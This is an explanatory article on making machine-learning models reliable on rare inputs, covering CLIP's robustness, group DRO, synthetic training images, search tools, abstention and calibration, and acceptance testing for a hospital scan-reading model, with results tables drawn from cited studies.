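CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested possible reasons for this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They matched 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, then trained one network on this text and another on the usual class labels. Both stayed close to the trend line for ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions alone did not add effective robustness.

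In the reverse experiment, the team took a more varied set of 15 million captioned photographs, reduced the captions to class labels by simple word matching, and trained a classifier without a language model. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same set. In earlier experiments, training on a random part of a collection had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the variety of its training pictures.

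A varied training collection might help only because it contains pictures like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training picture more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's pictures are. The resulting models were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed all drawings, paintings and other renditions, leaving 57 million natural photographs. CLIP models trained on these did much worse on renditions.

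The two results are compatible. CLIP can apparently recognise a drawing unlike any it saw in training, but only if it saw other drawings. A team should therefore check that its training data include each kind of input it cares about, but need not look for close matches to every case.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares models of three sizes trained on four text collections. On all ten tests, accuracy was higher when the words in the training text more closely resembled those in the test. Choosing training documents for this resemblance also raised scores. A developer could therefore improve a test score without making the model better at rare inputs in general.

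More data may also be the wrong remedy when a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that this was the main problem in the best models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Without time to reason, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

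### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead chooses the model that minimises

max over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss on group g. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of those with the highest loss.

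In the earlier example, a rare group made up 1% of the data, and the model got 5% of common cases and 50% of rare ones wrong, for an average error of 5.45%. A second model that got 8% of common cases and 15% of rare ones wrong would have a higher average error, 8.07%, but a lower worst-group error, so group DRO would select it. Reducing worst-group error also protects against changes in the mix of groups because, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the mixture with the highest loss always consists of the worst group alone.

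The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone must decide in advance which groups matter. It doesn't need labels for inputs the model receives after training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets, including Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The smallest group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

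At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three collections. Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. The networks still failed on new cases from the rare groups. Group DRO worked much better when the team stopped training early, before the networks had fitted every example.

| Collection | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
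|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst groups rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Early stopping alone was not enough, because a model trained the ordinary way and stopped at the same point scored only 6.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

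Small groups remain at a disadvantage because a model can memorise a few examples without learning what they have in common. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. A group with a hundredth as many examples has ten times as much added to its loss.

These experiments used classifiers, but *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same objective to language models, sorting prompts into groups by difficulty. This avoids having to name the groups, but it directs training towards hard prompts, which aren't necessarily rare. No version of the method protects a rare kind of input that goes unnoticed within a larger group.

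### Synthetic examples

A team with only a few dozen examples of a rare kind can use an image generator to make more. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) adapted a diffusion model to about 50 real pictures of a rare class. They did this separately for cracks in magnetic tiles and for a disease visible on chest X-rays. They then trained a classifier on real and synthetic pictures and tested it only on real ones.

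The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a fixed threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds.

| Synthetic pictures per real one | Tiles: F1 | Tiles: area | X-rays: F1 | X-rays: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.407 | 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.537 | 0.741 |

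F1 peaked at four synthetic pictures per real one in both cases. On the tiles, the area under the curve also more than doubled, so the classifier had become better at telling cracked tiles from sound ones, although it was still poor. On the X-rays, the area fell, so the classifier ranked the pictures less well than before. Its F1 rose because it flagged many more of them, which raised recall from 13% to 74%. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have achieved as much without any synthetic pictures.

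Song, Choi and Do (2026), in *TMI*, give stronger evidence that gains carry over to real photographs. They used LVIS, an image dataset with 1,203 object categories, 337 of which appear in ten or fewer training images. They generated 200,000 scenes from text descriptions and had an editing model add rare objects to 80,000 real photographs where a vision-language model suggested. They checked each edit by having a program locate the changed area, a detector look for the object, and the vision-language model confirm what it was.

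The table shows average precision on the rare categories for the larger of two networks, tested on real photographs.

| Training data | Rare categories |
|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 41.4 |
| Plus rare objects pasted in by an older method | 34.5 |
| Plus edited photographs, unchecked | 39.5 |
| Plus edited photographs, checked | 42.9 |
| Plus generated scenes | 47.5 |
| Plus generated scenes and checked edits | 49.1 |

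Unchecked edits and crude pasting made the network worse at the categories they were meant to help. Song and colleagues blame the unrealistic look of the pasted objects, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pasting method raised the score to 44.5 when it covered all categories. When only rare objects are pasted, the network may learn to treat signs of pasting as a mark of rare objects.

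Synthetic data works least well for rare inputs, where a team needs it most. A generator that draws four legs when asked for five produces a wrongly labelled example. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows that an ordinary diffusion model trained on few pictures of a class can produce nearly identical pictures of it. If the generator's own training data contain real examples, retrieving them is better than synthesising new ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) reports that training on retrieved pictures clearly beat training on synthetic ones, which contained visual flaws and wrong content. It suggests that synthesis is more promising for combinations missing from the generator's training data.

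### Looking things up

A language model with a search tool can look up a rare fact it hasn't memorised. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes one test of answering from memory and one of answering with web search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test, and GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%.

These pairs of scores do not measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions, filtered in different ways. The memory test kept only questions that five open models all got wrong, and the search test dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

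Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini models with and without search on the same questions. They took facts about obscure subjects from Wikipedia and made each question indirect, much like replacing "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of the questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models that match names in a text to Wikipedia entries, which requires both finding the right entry and choosing it. Models without extended reasoning searched more often, and more of their searches turned up the right entry. They were still less accurate than reasoning models, which wrote 1,400 to 3,100 tokens between searches. On the whole test, a small reasoning model did about as well as a model that did not reason, but it was 5–7% ahead on rare names.

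More recent models still make errors on long searches. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which does not specifically test rare facts, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall score, 68.8. Two DeepSeek models scored almost the same, although one made 37.5% fewer searches, so searching more does not guarantee better answers.

Search also adds cost and delay to every question, and it cannot help if no page contains the fact. It is of little use for counting the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog, because the answer is in the picture and looking up dogs would only reinforce the usual answer of four.

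### Declining to answer

A model can abstain from questions it cannot answer reliably and leave them to a person. This works only if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 84% of the time and always reports 84% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. A more useful measure is accuracy at a given response rate, which is the share of answers that are right when the model answers only a set fraction of questions, the ones it is most confident about.

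Suppose a model would get 840 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. It answers the 800 about which it is most confident:

| | Questions | Answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 770 | 745 (96.8%) |
| Rare | 100 | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 760 (95%) |

Accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 84% to 95%, and wrong answers fall from 160 to 40, but the model also withholds 80 right answers. If its average confidence on the 800 answers it gives is 95%, it is well calibrated overall, even though half of its answers to rare questions are wrong.

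Real models show the same trade-off. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a router predicts how to handle each question a language model gets. Averaged over 12 open models, its predictions were 88.8% accurate on the 80% of questions where its confidence was highest, and 94.3% accurate on the 50% where its confidence was highest.

The FACTS memory test records how often models decline to answer. In the table below, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

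| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

GPT-5 has slightly lower accuracy than o3 but gives about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 mini declines to answer two-thirds of the questions and still gets half of the rest wrong, so a model that often declines is not necessarily reliable.

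Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring teaches models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, and only three leading models scored above zero at its launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. When they did not answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining 64% and 81% of the time, respectively.

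Developers can train models to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for this response significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controls how often the model declines to answer.

Declining fails when the model is confidently wrong, as vision-language models often seemed to be about atypical anatomy.

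### When a model is good enough

Whether a model is good enough depends on its intended use, such as counting kidneys in scans at a general hospital. The hospital would first list the rare cases that matter there, such as horseshoe kidneys, single kidneys and transplanted kidneys. It would then set a maximum error rate for each, based on the harm a mistake could do and how well its own staff perform.

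Each kind of rare input needs enough test cases to show that the model's error rate is within the limit. For a limit of 5%, 59 cases without an error rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A limit of 1% requires 300 cases without an error. With 200 cases, the model can make up to four errors and still meet the 5% limit at the same confidence.

Testing more kinds of rare input requires a stricter test for each. If a model had an error rate of just over 5% on each of 20 kinds, it would have nearly a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and its chance of passing at least one could approach 64%. Requiring 117 cases without an error for each kind would bring the chance of passing at least one below 5%.

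The hospital should choose these cases by diagnosis, as in the matched-pair test. People should also check apparent errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that automatic grading can reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones, especially with obscure names.

The test cases must also be new to the model. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) keeps some of its questions private and leaves the testing to Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. A hospital could test the model on scans taken after training ended. If the developers use failed cases to improve the model, the next test needs different ones.

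The results should list common cases and each rare kind separately, with the number of cases, the response rate and the number of wrong answers. Otherwise a model could pass by declining to read every scan of a horseshoe kidney, or its errors on rare kinds could go unnoticed in the average. The approval should cover only the kinds listed. When staff come across a new kind, they can send those scans to a person until the hospital has enough cases to test the model on them.
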